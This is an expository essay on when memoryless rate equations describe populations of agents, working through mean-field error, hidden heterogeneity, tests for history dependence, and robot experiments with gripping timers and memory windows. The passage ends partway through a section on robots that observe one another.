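# Memoryless transition rates and agents that learn from their history

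## What a transition rate assumes about an agent

Rate equations are a standard tool for predicting how a population of agents divides among a few activities. An agent is anything that acts and can change what it is doing, such as an ant, a robot, a voter, a trader, or a program built on a language model. The modeller ignores individual histories and uses only the number of agents in each activity, such as how many robots are searching and how many are returning home, and the rates at which agents switch activities. Chemists use the same equations for reacting molecules, and ecologists use them for predators and prey.

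The method assumes that an agent's chance of doing something else in the next moment depends only on what the agent and the population are doing now. Agents that wait, remember or learn can break this assumption, because two of them doing the same thing at the same time may differ in what they are likely to do next.

### From one agent to a population

Each of N agents is in state A or state B. The population state is the number n of agents in B, so N − n are in A. The transition rate a is the probability per unit time that an agent in A moves to B, so over a very short interval dt the agent moves with probability a·dt. At a rate of 0.1 per hour, an agent in A has about one chance in 600 of moving during any given minute. The rate of moving from B to A is b.

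A constant rate determines the distribution of how long agents stay in A. Let S(t) be the probability that an agent that entered A at time zero is still there at time t. To be there at t + dt, it must have lasted until t and then not moved, so S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − a·dt), and the solution is S(t) = e^(−at). Waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. Under this distribution, an agent that has already spent nine hours in A has the same distribution of remaining time as one that arrived a minute ago. If the rate changes because the population changes, waiting times are no longer exponential, but an agent's chance of leaving at any given moment still doesn't depend on how long it has been in A.

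This is a case of the Markov property, or memorylessness. In *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes*, the physicist van Kampen (1998) says a process has this property if, given any list of its past values, the conditional probabilities of its future values depend only on the latest value in the list. He adds that such processes are a very small minority of all random processes, and that they are popular because two functions determine them completely.

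With the property in hand, one can write an equation for the whole population. Let P(n) be the probability that exactly n agents are in B. Agents move one at a time, so the population can reach n only from n − 1 or from n + 1, and it leaves n whenever anyone moves:

dP(n)/dt = a(N − n + 1)P(n − 1) + b(n + 1)P(n + 1) − [a(N − n) + bn]P(n)

This is the master equation. It is really N + 1 coupled equations, one for each possible n, and it gives the averages and the scatter around them. For most systems of interest nobody can solve it by hand. Multiplying it by n and summing over all n leaves a single equation for the average, which angle brackets denote:

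d⟨n⟩/dt = a(N − ⟨n⟩) − b⟨n⟩

In the rate equation, arrivals from A raise the average number of agents in B and departures lower it. With 100 agents, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, that average settles at 25.

Such equations can work well even when their assumption is false in detail. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg (2004), in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled groups of one to ten robots that gathered twenty pucks and carried them to a home area while avoiding one another. In their equations, a robot carrying a puck arrives home at a constant rate, as if a robot halfway there were no closer to arriving than one that had just set out. The predicted time to finish the job still agreed well with simulations, once the equations included the simulations' finding that robots lost more time per encounter in larger groups.

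### Two approximations that are easy to confuse

In the two-state example, the step from master equation to rate equation is exact when the rates are constant, but not when agents respond to one another. Suppose that agents in A copy agents in B, so that a = c·n/N for some constant c. The average flow into B is then c⟨n(N − n)⟩/N, but the rate equation must be written in terms of ⟨n⟩ alone. The usual step is the mean-field approximation, which replaces the average of the function with the function of the average, giving c⟨n⟩(N − ⟨n⟩)/N. This treats each agent as if it met the population average, and here it overstates the flow by c times the variance of n, divided by N.

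The mean-field formula can predict a flow where there is none. Suppose an experiment with ten copying agents is repeated many times, and all ten have ended up in A in half the runs and in B in the other half. The average number in each state is five, so the formula gives a flow of 2.5c agents per unit time. The true flow is zero, because the agents in each run are all in the same state and copying changes nothing. The mean-field rate equation fails here even though the agents have no memory and the master equation describes them exactly.

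Suppose a thousand agents never interact, and each stays in A for exactly one hour before moving to B. A mean-field approximation introduces no error here, because there are no interactions to average. But a memoryless model with the same mean waiting time predicts that 39 percent of the agents will have left after half an hour, when none have. In many systems, a larger population reduces the mean-field error because the relative scatter around the average shrinks, but it does not reduce the error from assuming that agents are memoryless.

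Published validations mostly concern the scatter. Lerman and colleagues note that the mean-field step is safe when the distribution of n has a single narrow peak, and cite work on task allocation in ants in which averaged and fully random models agreed in colonies of as few as ten. *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems* (Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan, 2004) gives the general rule that discrepancies grow as swarms get smaller. Such agreement is not evidence that a model of a different kind of agent can leave out history.

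### How the past gets in

Whether a process is memoryless depends on the variables that describe it. Van Kampen gives the example of a walker on a line who tends to keep going in the same direction. The next step depends on the walker's previous position as well as the present one, so position alone is not a Markov process, but the two positions together are. History also stops mattering when its effects fade quickly. A particle jostled in a liquid has a velocity as well as a position, but under strong friction the velocity settles so fast that position alone is enough.

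The past can affect an agent's behaviour in roughly four ways. The simplest is through the time already spent in a state. A robot may give up after a fixed wait, and a voter may become less likely to change an opinion the longer they hold it. Some agents store observations and act on them, for instance by using the last few things they met. Others keep no record but use experience to update learned values, such as an estimate of how well each action has worked. Their policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action) then depends on those values. Finally, an agent with a fixed rule may live among agents that are changing, so the same number of agents doing each thing can lead to different futures depending on what the others have experienced.

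A modeller can account for an agent's history in several ways. State augmentation adds variables to the agent's state until its past no longer helps to predict its future. Age structure groups the agents in each state by how long they have been there, which suits semi-Markov processes, where the future depends on the present state and the time already spent in it. A delay equation lets the present rate of change depend on the population at an earlier time. A memory kernel weights every past moment by its effect on the present rate, though van Kampen warns that writing a master equation with such a kernel does not by itself define a non-Markov process. For agents that learn, a modeller can track the distribution of learned values across the population instead of a few counts.

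### Falling rates without memory

Before reaching for any of these, one has to know that there is a memory to model. Suppose that half the agents in A leave at 0.1 per hour and half at 1.0 per hour, that nobody comes back, and that an observer cannot tell the two sorts apart. Each agent is perfectly memoryless. At time t the fraction of slow agents still waiting is e^(−0.1t) and that of fast agents is e^(−t), so the average switching rate among those still waiting is

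[0.1·e^(−0.1t) + 1.0·e^(−t)] / [e^(−0.1t) + e^(−t)]

| Hours since the start | Fast agents among those still waiting | Average switching rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.11 |

Because the agents that leave A quickly have already gone, it looks to the observer as though agents become attached to A the longer they stay.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the general formula and several cases. The rates at which released prisoners reoffend and former smokers relapse both fall with time. Either decline could occur because individuals' resolve strengthens, or because the group contains both low-risk and high-risk people, each with a constant risk. In one example, four fifths of a group have a rate of 0.06 and one fifth have a rate of 0.01, and the average falls from 0.05 towards 0.01 although no individual's rate changes.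 Selection can also hide real change. If part of the population is immune and the risk for the rest rises steadily, the observed rate may rise and then fall.

A falling switching rate shows that one constant rate for everybody is the wrong model, but it does not prove memory. Robot models can have the same problem, since Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan acknowledge that theirs describe each feature of the robots by its mean and leave out the spread.

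Something similar happens at the population level. *From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model* (Banisch, 2015) studies agents that hold one of two opinions. At each step one agent meets a neighbour and usually copies its opinion, but with a small probability p adopts the opposite one. In one example, 100 agents form two weakly linked communities of 50. When 50 agents in total hold the first opinion, both communities may be evenly split, in which case about half of all steps change the total. Alternatively, one community may be unanimously for and the other unanimously against, in which case the chance of a change per step falls towards p as the links weaken. Earlier totals help to distinguish these cases, so the total is not Markov even though no agent has a memory. Keeping a separate count for each community makes the description exactly Markov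 again.

Banisch also measured the size of the effect as the information past totals add about the next total, beyond what the present total gives. The effect was zero when agents mixed freely. It was largest when links were weak and p was moderately small, and it shrank again when p was very small.

### Testing for dependence on history

The direct test compares the probability of switching given only the present state with the probability given both the present state and the past. If the process is memoryless, the two are equal. In practice, one groups all the observations of agents now in A by where the agent was one step earlier, then counts how many in each group move next. *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) sets out the classical theory, which connects likelihood-ratio tests with the chi-square tests used on tables of counts. For events in continuous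 time, *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* describes Titman and Putter's version, which splits individuals now in the same state by the state they were in at some earlier date and compares their transition rates. Medical modellers use such checks to choose a model. In the tutorial *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework*, adding a variable for patients' history made the Markov assumption look unreasonable and led to a semi-Markov model.

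The test can also help choose how much history to include in the state. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020, *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*) first test the present observation alone, then keep adding earlier ones until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If it keeps rejecting however far back they go, they suspect a hidden variable that no finite stretch of observations captures. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that lengthening the state makes testing harder, because each past observation is one more variable to condition on, and testing conditional independence is already hard when those variables are continuous.

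Passing a test for memorylessness may be only weak evidence that a process is memoryless. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) first uses a flexible model to remove whatever the present observation and action can predict about the next observation. It then scores history dependence by how much the two previous observations and actions reduce the remaining prediction error. Mysore added noise that carried over from one moment to the next and increased the carry-over in stages. Across 16 combinations of a simulated control task and a learning algorithm, the score rose with the carry-over in seven and fell in eight. The failures came mainly in tasks with few observed variables, where the flexible model had already absorbed the signal that the score was supposed to detect.

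A rejection of the Markov property is also hard to interpret, because hidden differences between agents produce one. Suppose the fast and slow agents from the earlier example switch back and forth, at the same rate in both directions, and are observed once an hour. Overall, 26 percent are in a different state from an hour before. The figure is 37 percent for agents that had changed in the previous hour and 22 percent for those that had not, so any pooled test will reject the Markov property given enough data. Yet a slow agent has a 9 percent chance of being in a different state an hour later, and a fast one has a 43 percent chance, regardless of what it did before.

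The economist Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this spurious state dependence. He reserves "true" state dependence for cases where an experience makes a person behave differently later from an otherwise identical person who did not have it. He pictures people drawing balls from urns, where red means that an event happens. If everyone has an identical urn and returns each ball, past draws don't help to predict the next one. If the urns differ from person to person but never change, a person's record helps only because it reveals which urn they have. If drawing red adds more red balls, each red draw makes later ones more likely. In his last scheme, part of each urn's contents is replaced at random, regardless of the draws, so the record is informative but becomes less so over time.

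Heckman proposes testing for the effect of the past within individuals, either by using one person's long history or by pooling many people and allowing each their own baseline. Without these baselines, people with a high propensity to work tend to be working both now and in the past, and the regression mistakes this for an effect of past work. In his data on married women's employment, estimates that handled these differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work, though an effect remained after careful correction for women past their childbearing years. Individual baselines assume that each person's propensity is fixed, so they don't account for one that drifts, as in his last urn. With software agents, we can test more directly by copying an agent, giving the copies different pasts, and putting them in the same situation.

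### The cost of putting memory into the state

Lerman and colleagues stated in 2004 that artificial agents that plan, or that use memory of past actions to decide, do not satisfy the Markov property directly. Counting the contents of an agent's memory as part of its state can always restore the property, but may result in "a vast expansion in the number of states to consider".

Including an agent's memory in its state quickly increases the number of states. An agent with two actions and a record of its last three yes-or-no observations has 2 × 2³ = 16 states, and one with a record of ten has 2,048. A rate equation has one variable per state, which a computer can manage in both cases. The master equation has one for every way of distributing the population over those states. For 100 agents, there are 101 ways with two states and about 2.4 × 10^18 with 16. If learned values vary continuously,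 the number of states is infinite unless the modeller rounds them off. If the next step depends on every earlier one, adding a few variables isn't enough to make the process memoryless. Van Kampen's example is a polymer chain modelled as a walk that may never cross its own path.

Lerman and colleagues concluded that their simple models could not describe agents with memory, learning or deliberation, but they left room to extend them. For example, a robot might estimate how crowded its surroundings are from the number of robots it has met, and its transition rates would then depend on that number. The equations could include the effect of this learning on the group without describing the learning itself. A robot that keeps only a running count of its encounters adds far fewer states to the model than one that remembers every encounter in order.

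## Robots that wait a fixed time for help

A timer is one of the simplest kinds of history an agent can carry. In *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*, Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues (2001) studied robots that waited a set time for a partner and then gave up. The robots, small wheeled Kheperas with grippers, had to pull sticks out of holes in the floor of a round arena 80 cm across. The sticks were too long for one robot to lift clear, so pulling one out took two robots.

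A robot wandered until its sensors detected something thin enough to be a stick, then gripped it and raised it halfway out of its hole. If a second robot found the stick before a preset gripping time ran out, it pulled the stick all the way out, both robots went back to searching, and the experimenter put the stick back. Otherwise, the first robot let go and resumed its search. The robots sent no signals and met only by chance.

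Ijspeert and colleagues put two to six robots in an arena with four sticks and tried gripping times of 5, 30, 100 and 500 seconds, in 20 runs of about 20 minutes each. This gave only one run for each combination of group size and gripping time, so they added two kinds of simulation. One reproduced the robots' sensors and movements. The other picked what each robot met at random, using probabilities calculated from the geometry of the arena, but still kept a separate timer for each robot. Almost all the results from real robots lay within one standard deviation of the simulated averages.

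With more robots than sticks, the collaboration rate (sticks pulled out per minute) rose with the gripping time and then levelled off. Long waits did no harm because some robot was always free to help. With fewer robots than sticks, long waits lowered the rate, and in the extreme case every robot ends up holding a different stick forever. An intermediate gripping time was therefore best. For two identical robots, the best value tried was 30 seconds. In simulation, a pair with gripping times of 5 and 500 seconds had a rate about 50 percent higher than the best identical pair, because one robot specialised in waiting and the other in helping.

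### A release rate instead of a timer

A rate equation for this experiment needs two states, searching and gripping. Suppose the gripping time is 30 seconds. A robot that took hold two seconds ago will not give up within the next second, while one that took hold 29.5 seconds ago will, unless help arrives first. Both robots are in the gripping state, but their chances of giving up depend on how long they have been in it, so the process is semi-Markov.

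Lerman and colleagues first removed the timer. In their simplified version, a gripping robot lets go at a constant rate r. Let S be the average number of robots searching, G the number gripping and M the number of sticks. Then

dS/dt = −fS(M − G) + hSG + rG

The first term counts searching robots that find a free stick and grip it. There are M − G free sticks, and a searching robot meets any particular one at rate f. The second term counts successes, in which a searching robot reaches a gripping robot from a usable direction and the gripping robot goes back to searching. A searching robot reaches any particular gripping robot this way at rate h. The helper resumes searching straight after, so it does not change the count. The last term counts robots that give up. Since the total number of robots N = S + G is fixed, no second equation is needed.

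The rates f and h come from measurements on one or two robots. A Khepera moves at 8 cm per second and detects things across a width of 14 cm, so it sweeps 112 square centimetres per second in an arena of about 5,000 square centimetres. That makes f about 0.022 per second, which means the robot meets a given stick about once every 45 seconds. With four free sticks, a searching robot finds one in about 11 seconds on average. The rate h is only 35 percent of f, because a robot mistakes a held stick for an obstacle unless it approaches from the far side.

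In the steady state, as many robots take hold of sticks as let go of them:

fS(M − G) = hSG + rG

The collaboration rate is hSG. Because S and G add up to N, the rate is highest when half the robots are searching and half are gripping, so its maximum is hN²/4. Doubling the number of robots therefore quadruples the best possible rate, until they start getting in one another's way. Ijspeert and colleagues had also found that each robot's output rose as they added robots, up to the six they had.

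Putting S = G = N/2 into the steady state gives the best release rate, r = fM − (f + h)N/2. This is positive only if there are fewer than 2/(1 + h/f) robots per stick, or 1.48 with the measured values. With more robots per stick than that, more than half the robots are searching even if no robot ever lets go, so longer waits always help.

### Putting the timer back

The version with an explicit gripping time came earlier, from Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues (2001), in *A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*. It keeps the first two terms and changes the third. The robots that give up now are those that took hold exactly one gripping time T ago and have had no help since:

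dS/dt = −fS(t)[M − G(t)] + hS(t)G(t) + fS(t − T)[M − G(t − T)]·U(t)

The factor fS(t − T)[M − G(t − T)] is the rate at which robots were taking hold of sticks at time t − T. U(t) is the fraction of those robots that nobody has helped. To find it, one cuts the interval from t − T to t into short steps and multiplies together the chances that no helper arrives in each, which gives

U(t) = exp(−h ∫ S(u) du), with the integral running from t − T to t.

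This is a delay equation, so solving it requires knowing how many robots were searching at every moment of the past T seconds. For the first T seconds of an experiment, U is zero because no robot has yet held a stick long enough to give up.

Every steady state of the timed model is also a steady state of the memoryless model with a suitably chosen release rate. If helpers reach a gripping robot at a constant rate q = hS, a robot with a timer holds on for an average of (1 − e^(−qT))/q, counting both successes and failures. A robot that lets go at a constant rate r holds on for an average of 1/(q + r). These averages are equal when r = q/(e^(qT) − 1). The two models have the same maximum collaboration rate and the same critical ratio of 1.48, and differ only in how long a robot should be prepared to wait. For four sticks and the measured rates, the formulas give the following waits.

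| Robots | Best average wait with a constant release rate | Best fixed gripping time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 s | 16 s |
| 3 | 23 s | 20 s |
| 4 | 35 s | 28 s |
| 5 | 72 s | 45 s |
| 6 | no optimum | no optimum |

The "average wait" is how long a robot would wait if no help came. The values in the two columns are close when there are few robots and differ more as the number of robots approaches the critical ratio.

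### How well both models match the robots

Both models reproduce the two regimes, but they place the boundary slightly differently from Ijspeert and colleagues, who describe a plateau whenever robots outnumber sticks. The equations still give an optimum for five robots and four sticks. The difference is small, since in either model five robots that never let go achieve 97 percent of the maximum, and so few runs could hardly reveal a 3 percent loss. The boundary also depends on how easy it is to help. Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon (2004), in *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, reduced the usable range of approach to a tenth of its measured value and found an optimum even with 20 robots and 16 sticks.

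For two robots, the predicted best waits of 16 and 17 seconds are about half the 30 seconds found in the experiments. The models with and without the timer give nearly the same answer, so the timer cannot explain the gap. The gap probably arises because both models leave out the ten seconds or so that a robot spends identifying and gripping a stick. Each abandoned attempt wastes more time when this is included, and a rough calculation suggests that this roughly doubles the best wait.

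Averaging causes a larger error. With two robots, one can list every case (both searching, one gripping, both gripping) and solve the memoryless model exactly. At its best release rate, the pair pulls out a stick about every four minutes, but the rate equation gives one every two minutes. This is the mean-field error again. The equation multiplies an average of one searching robot by an average of one gripping robot, although the pair is split that way only about half the time.

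The same weakness is clearer with four robots and four sticks. If the robots never let go, both rate equations settle at 77 percent of the maximum collaboration rate, but four real robots would eventually each be holding a stick, and work would stop for good.

Martinoli and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in a more detailed model. They gave each manoeuvre its measured duration, including the ten seconds for gripping, and ran the model both robot by robot and as a set of averaged equations, with the same timers in both. For groups of two, four and six robots, the robot-by-robot version agreed well with sensor-based simulations, but the averaged equations did not. With 8, 16 or 24 robots and 16 sticks in a larger arena, both versions agreed with the simulations. The two versions differed again at 200 to 600 robots. Martinoli and colleagues attributed this difference to the way nonlinear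 equations handle averages, but did not calculate how large it should be.

The real robots did slightly worse than the simulated ones. Martinoli and colleagues blame the grippers, which sometimes sensed the arm's position wrongly and dropped a stick early. So these robots did not always wait for the full set time.

### Replacing one wait with several short ones

The linear chain trick is an option between a constant release rate and an exact timer, and it still uses ordinary rate equations. It divides a wait into k stages that an agent must pass through in order. The time in each stage is exponentially distributed, so this form of state augmentation makes the model memoryless again. Hurtado and Kirosingh (2018), in *Generalizations of the 'Linear Chain Trick'*, trace the method back at least to 1973.

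For a wait of k stages to average T, an agent must leave each stage at rate k/T. Each stage then has mean T/k and variance (T/k)². The stages are independent, so their variances add up to k(T/k)² = T²/k. The total wait has an Erlang distribution with a standard deviation of T/√k.

For the stick-pullers, G splits into G₁, G₂ and so on up to G_k, and help can arrive at any stage:

dG₁/dt = fS(M − G) − hSG₁ − (k/T)G₁

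dG_j/dt = (k/T)G_(j−1) − hSG_j − (k/T)G_j, for j = 2 to k

Robots give up by leaving the last stage, at a total rate of (k/T)G_k. The stages are a rough record of how long a robot has been waiting, and do not correspond to different actions by the robot.

The table below uses an average wait of 30 seconds. The middle columns show what happens if nobody comes to help. The last column gives the share of attempts that still fail if one other robot is searching all the time.

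| Stages | Standard deviation of the wait | Given up by 15 s | Still holding at 45 s | Attempts that fail with one robot searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 39% | 22% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 15 s | 14% | 15% | 79.7% |
| 20 | 6.7 s | 0.3% | 2% | 79.2% |
| Exact timer | 0 s | 0% | 0% | 79.1% |

A one-stage wait is the same as a constant release rate. Going from one stage to twenty changes the timing of releases a great deal, but it changes the failure rate by less than two percentage points. A helper arrives only about every two minutes, so few robots get help within 30 seconds, however the waiting times are distributed. The distribution matters much more when the average wait is 300 seconds. A constant release rate then gives 30 percent failures and an exact timer gives 10 percent, because many robots with a constant rate give up long before the average.

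Hurtado and Kirosingh match waits measured in an experiment by setting k to the squared mean divided by the variance, rounded to a whole number. Nearly fixed waits therefore require long chains. If the standard deviation is 5 percent of the mean, the chain needs 400 stages. *A distributed-delay model for the El Niño Southern Oscillation* (2026) avoids long chains by keeping a fixed minimum delay and adding a few stages after it, although the result is still a delay equation. *On Erlang ODE approximations of differential equations with distributed time delays* (2025) combines several Erlang distributions to approximate waits that no single chain fits. It proves that the approximation converges for continuous, bounded memory kernels if the number of terms grows fast enough. Very irregular waits, with occasional extremely long ones, are harder to handle this way.

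### When the timing shows

These versions differ most clearly when many robots start waiting at about the same time. At the start of an experiment, every robot is searching, and most soon find a stick. With an exact timer, none of them can give up until a full gripping time has passed, so the number searching falls below its long-run level. It recovers as the first unsuccessful robots return to searching together. They then find new sticks at about the same time, so the cycle repeats, but more weakly.

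Lerman and colleagues plot such a case for half as many robots as sticks and a gripping time that works out to 56 seconds in the four-stick arena. The number of searching robots oscillates before it settles, with a period set by the gripping time. The memoryless version cannot oscillate because, with the number of sticks constant, it is a single equation in which the current number of searching robots determines whether that number rises or falls. The number can therefore only move steadily towards its final value. A chain of several stages can overshoot, but a short chain spreads out the robots' return times and weakens the effect.

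These swings hardly affect a collaboration rate averaged over a 20-minute run. They would matter to someone predicting how many robots would be free one minute after a restart, or to someone who changed the gripping time during a run and judged the result too soon.

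## Robots that act on a window of recent observations

A stick-pulling robot keeps track only of how long it has been holding on. *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi robot systems* (Lerman, Jones and colleagues, 2006) models robots that remember what they have seen. Red and green pucks are scattered around an arena, and each robot collects one colour at a time. The share of robots collecting each colour should match that colour's share of the pucks, so if 30 percent of the pucks are red, 30 percent of the robots should be collecting red. The robots don't know the overall proportions and can't send messages. Each robot keeps a record of the last pucks it saw, called a memory window, and regularly uses it to decide which colour to collect.

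Two robots collecting red may have different observations in their windows, and so different chances of switching. One could treat the window's contents as part of the robot's state, as a later section does for language-model agents. Lerman and colleagues instead average over the windows, which leaves a single equation.

### Averaging over windows

Let M₀ be the number of pucks and μ the fraction that are red. A robot comes across pucks at random at an average rate αM₀, where α depends on its speed and field of view. The window covers the last h units of time (in the previous section, h was the helping rate). The numbers of red and green pucks in the window then follow independent Poisson distributions with means αM₀hμ and αM₀h(1 − μ).

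Robots make decisions at rate ε. If x is the red fraction in its window, a robot collecting green switches to red with probability x, and a robot collecting red switches to green with probability 1 − x. A robot with an empty window does not switch. While the window contains something, the probability p that the robot is collecting red changes as

dp/dt = εx(1 − p) − ε(1 − x)p

The value of x is difficult to model because it is random and it changes gradually, as most of the window's contents stay the same from one moment to the next. Lerman and colleagues therefore use the annealed approximation. At every moment, they replace the robot's real history with a fresh random one drawn from the Poisson distributions, then average over these draws.

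Each puck in the window is red with probability μ, so the expected value of x is μ however many pucks there are. The window is empty with probability e^(−αhM₀). The average probability of switching to red is therefore μ(1 − e^(−αhM₀)), the one for green is (1 − μ)(1 − e^(−αhM₀)), and the equation becomes

dp/dt = ε(1 − e^(−αhM₀))(μ − p)

The robots act independently, so p is also the expected fraction of robots collecting red. p approaches μ exponentially, at rate ε(1 − e^(−αhM₀)). If αM₀ is 0.1, a robot sees one puck every ten units of time on average, and the rate is 0.63ε for h = 10 and 0.99ε for h = 50. The longer window speeds convergence here only because more robots have at least one observation to act on, and lengthening it further would barely raise the rate.

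### Lag after a sudden change

Now suppose that the red fraction jumps from μ to μ + Δ at time zero, and that windows are rarely empty. At a later time t, a share t/h of the window dates from after the jump, so the average probability of switching to red is μ + Δt/h. It goes on rising until the window has completely refilled. Up to that moment the solution is

p(t) = μ + (Δ/h)[t − (1 − e^(−εt))/ε]

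and afterwards the remaining gap closes at rate ε. If robots make many decisions in the time a window covers, the adjustment takes about h. If they make few, it takes about 1/ε and the window hardly matters.

A model with constant rates for each mix of pucks would miss the effect of when the pucks changed. Two populations may have the same fraction of robots collecting red and face the same pucks, yet that fraction may change at different speeds because the pucks changed at different times. But the observations in the robots' windows depend only on the pucks, so the modeller can work out the changing rates in advance and doesn't need a delay equation.

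Lerman and colleagues tested the model on 20 robots and 50 pucks in a realistic physics simulator. Whenever a robot picked up a puck, another of the same colour appeared at a random place. The robots looked around and made a decision every 2 metres, or about every ten seconds, and saw about two pucks each time. They all began by collecting red pucks, which made up 30 percent of the total. That share rose to 80 percent after 500 seconds and fell to 50 percent after 1,000. The robots' windows held a fixed number of sightings (10, 50 or 100), whereas the model's window covers a fixed time. The difference is small when the rate of sightings is steady.

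The table gives the formulas' results for these values. Its second column is the standard error of a robot's estimate when half the pucks are red and sightings are independent.

| Pucks in the window | Error of one robot's estimate | Time to refill the window | Time for the population to make half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 48 s | 34 s |
| 50 | 7 points | 240 s | 130 s |
| 100 | 5 points | 480 s | 250 s |

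Robots given the true proportions would complete half the change in 7 seconds. A robot needs four times as many sightings to halve its error, so its window takes four times as long to refill.

Averaged over ten runs, the simulated populations followed the predicted curves closely, and the time they took to adjust grew in proportion to the window's length. Lerman and colleagues took every parameter from the robots and the arena rather than fitting any, which makes this a stronger test than most. They judged the agreement from plotted curves, without a numerical measure of error.

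The long-run averages were less exact. When 30, 50 and 80 percent of the pucks were red, 28, 47 and 70 percent of the robots were collecting red, using windows of ten pucks. Lag cannot explain the shortfall, because in two of the three phases the fraction was falling from a higher value, so lag would have left it too high. The scatter around each average matched the binomial distribution expected of independent robots, but Lerman and colleagues based that distribution on the measured averages instead of the predicted ones.

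### When noise matters

Under this decision rule, a population with short windows is no more erratic than one with long windows. A robot whose window is 70 percent red chooses red with probability 0.7, and one whose window is 30 percent red does so with probability 0.3. Averaged over all the windows that chance could produce, the probability of choosing red is still μ. A snapshot of 20 robots has the same scatter whether they remember ten pucks or a hundred, so a designer using this rule has little reason to choose a long window.

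Noise does matter when the rule is curved. Burridge, Gao and Mao (2015), in *Does good memory help you win games?*, studied agents that choose between two sources of income and share each source's random yield with everyone else who chose it. The agents compare the average payoffs over the last τ rounds, and their probability of switching follows an S-shaped curve whose steepness is β. Averaging this curve over the noise gives nearly the same curve with a lower steepness:

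β√(2τ / (2τ + πβ²σ²))

where σ²/τ is the variance of the estimated difference in payoffs. In their example with β = 10, when payoffs are equal on average, agents with a window of 5 rounds behave on average as if the steepness were 1.4. With 500 rounds it is 8.2. Agents with short windows therefore choose the worse source more often. Too few of them end up at the richer source, so each agent there earns more on average than an agent at the poorer one. This memoryless description works as long as the population barely changes in the time a window covers.

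Longer memory can also make agents unresponsive. In Erban and Haskovec (2025), *Impact of memory on clustering in spontaneous particle aggregation*, simulated animals move less in crowded surroundings, and crowding affects their movement through a chain of internal variables. Lengthening the chain to three or four variables produced fewer, larger clusters. As the chain grew further, more animals ended up outside any cluster.

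A robot can avoid a fixed compromise between noise and lag by keeping all its evidence until its environment seems to have changed. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that judge whether a floor has more black or white tiles. Each robot adds up how far new samples depart from its current estimate, and discards its counts when the sum passes a threshold. When five robots shared all their samples and the white fraction shifted by 40 percentage points, they detected the change in 20 seconds on average. A shift of 10 points took 131 seconds to detect, the robots missed 12 percent of such shifts, and nearly half of all detections were false alarms. Larger or clustered tiles also appeared to cause false alarms, because they made successive samples less independent. Robots that spaced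 out their samples in response were more accurate.

### Where the annealed approximation breaks down

The approximation works so well for the puck-collecting robots because the two switching probabilities sum to one. A robot that makes a decision therefore ends up collecting red with probability x, whichever colour it was collecting before. The equation for a robot with a given window simplifies to dp/dt = ε(x − p). Because this equation contains no product of x and p, averaging it over all histories is exact, even though the real x changes slowly.

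*Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) has a similar result for agents whose switching probabilities depend linearly on a personal preference. If each agent draws a new preference at every step, only the mean preference affects the population.

Empty windows are an exception even under the original rule. Suppose again that αM₀ = 0.1 and h = 10, with one decision per unit of time on average. The annealed equation predicts that only 4 percent of the initial gap remains after five units. But 22 percent of real robots will have seen nothing during those five units or the ten before, so they cannot have switched. At least 22 percent of the gap therefore remains. In the approximation, a robot with an empty window has a new chance of a non-empty one at every moment, but a real robot has to wait until it encounters a puck. The simulations had enough pucks that this did not matter.

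With other rules, the error can persist indefinitely. Suppose that a robot's probability of switching to a colour is the square of that colour's fraction in its window, that each window holds two pucks, and that 80 percent of pucks are red. Then 64 percent of windows are all red, 32 percent are mixed and 4 percent are all green. The average probability of switching to red is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.72, and to green it is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.12. The annealed approximation predicts that 0.72/0.84, or 86 percent, of the robots will be collecting red. But if the robots make many decisions before their windows change, those with all-red windows keep collecting red and those with mixed windows spend half their time on each colour, so on average 80 percent collect red. Using the true fraction of red pucks, without sampling noise, gives 94 percent.

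The switching probabilities in this example don't sum to one, so the average involves the product of a robot's switching probabilities and its present state. The two are correlated, because a robot's colour is evidence of what is in its window. The annealed approximation removes this correlation by drawing a new window for each decision. It is accurate if real windows also change completely between decisions.

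Physicists have met the same limit in random networks of on-off elements. *Closing probabilities in the Kauffman model* applies the approximation to these networks and credits it to Derrida and Pomeau. The approximation works better when the network is chaotic than when most of it is nearly frozen, and the paper suggests that it requires the system to lose the memory of its history.

### Robots that also watch one another

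Whether a window leads to a delay equation depends on what the agents observe. Lerman's *A Model of Adaptation in Collaborative Multi-Agent Systems* studies stick-pulling robots that count the sticks and robots they meet and use the ratio to set their release rate. Its model of average behaviour predicts up to 15 percent more collaboration than with fixed rates in the cases considered. The window's length doesn't affect this result, because the numbers of sticks and robots never change and the model leaves out the noise in the robots' counts.

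Lerman, Jones and colleagues also tested puck-collecting robots that observe what other robots are collecting, which does change. Let x be the red fraction of the pucks a robot remembers and y the red fraction of the robots it remembers. A robot collecting green switches to red with probability x·g(x − y), and one collecting red switches to green with probability (1 − x)·g(y − x). They tried two versions of g. The linear version is g(z) = z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so a robot switches to a colour only if that colour's share of the remembered pucks is larger than its share of the remembered robots. The power version, g(z) = 100^z/100, is always positive, so a robot can switch even when the colour's share of the pucks is not larger.

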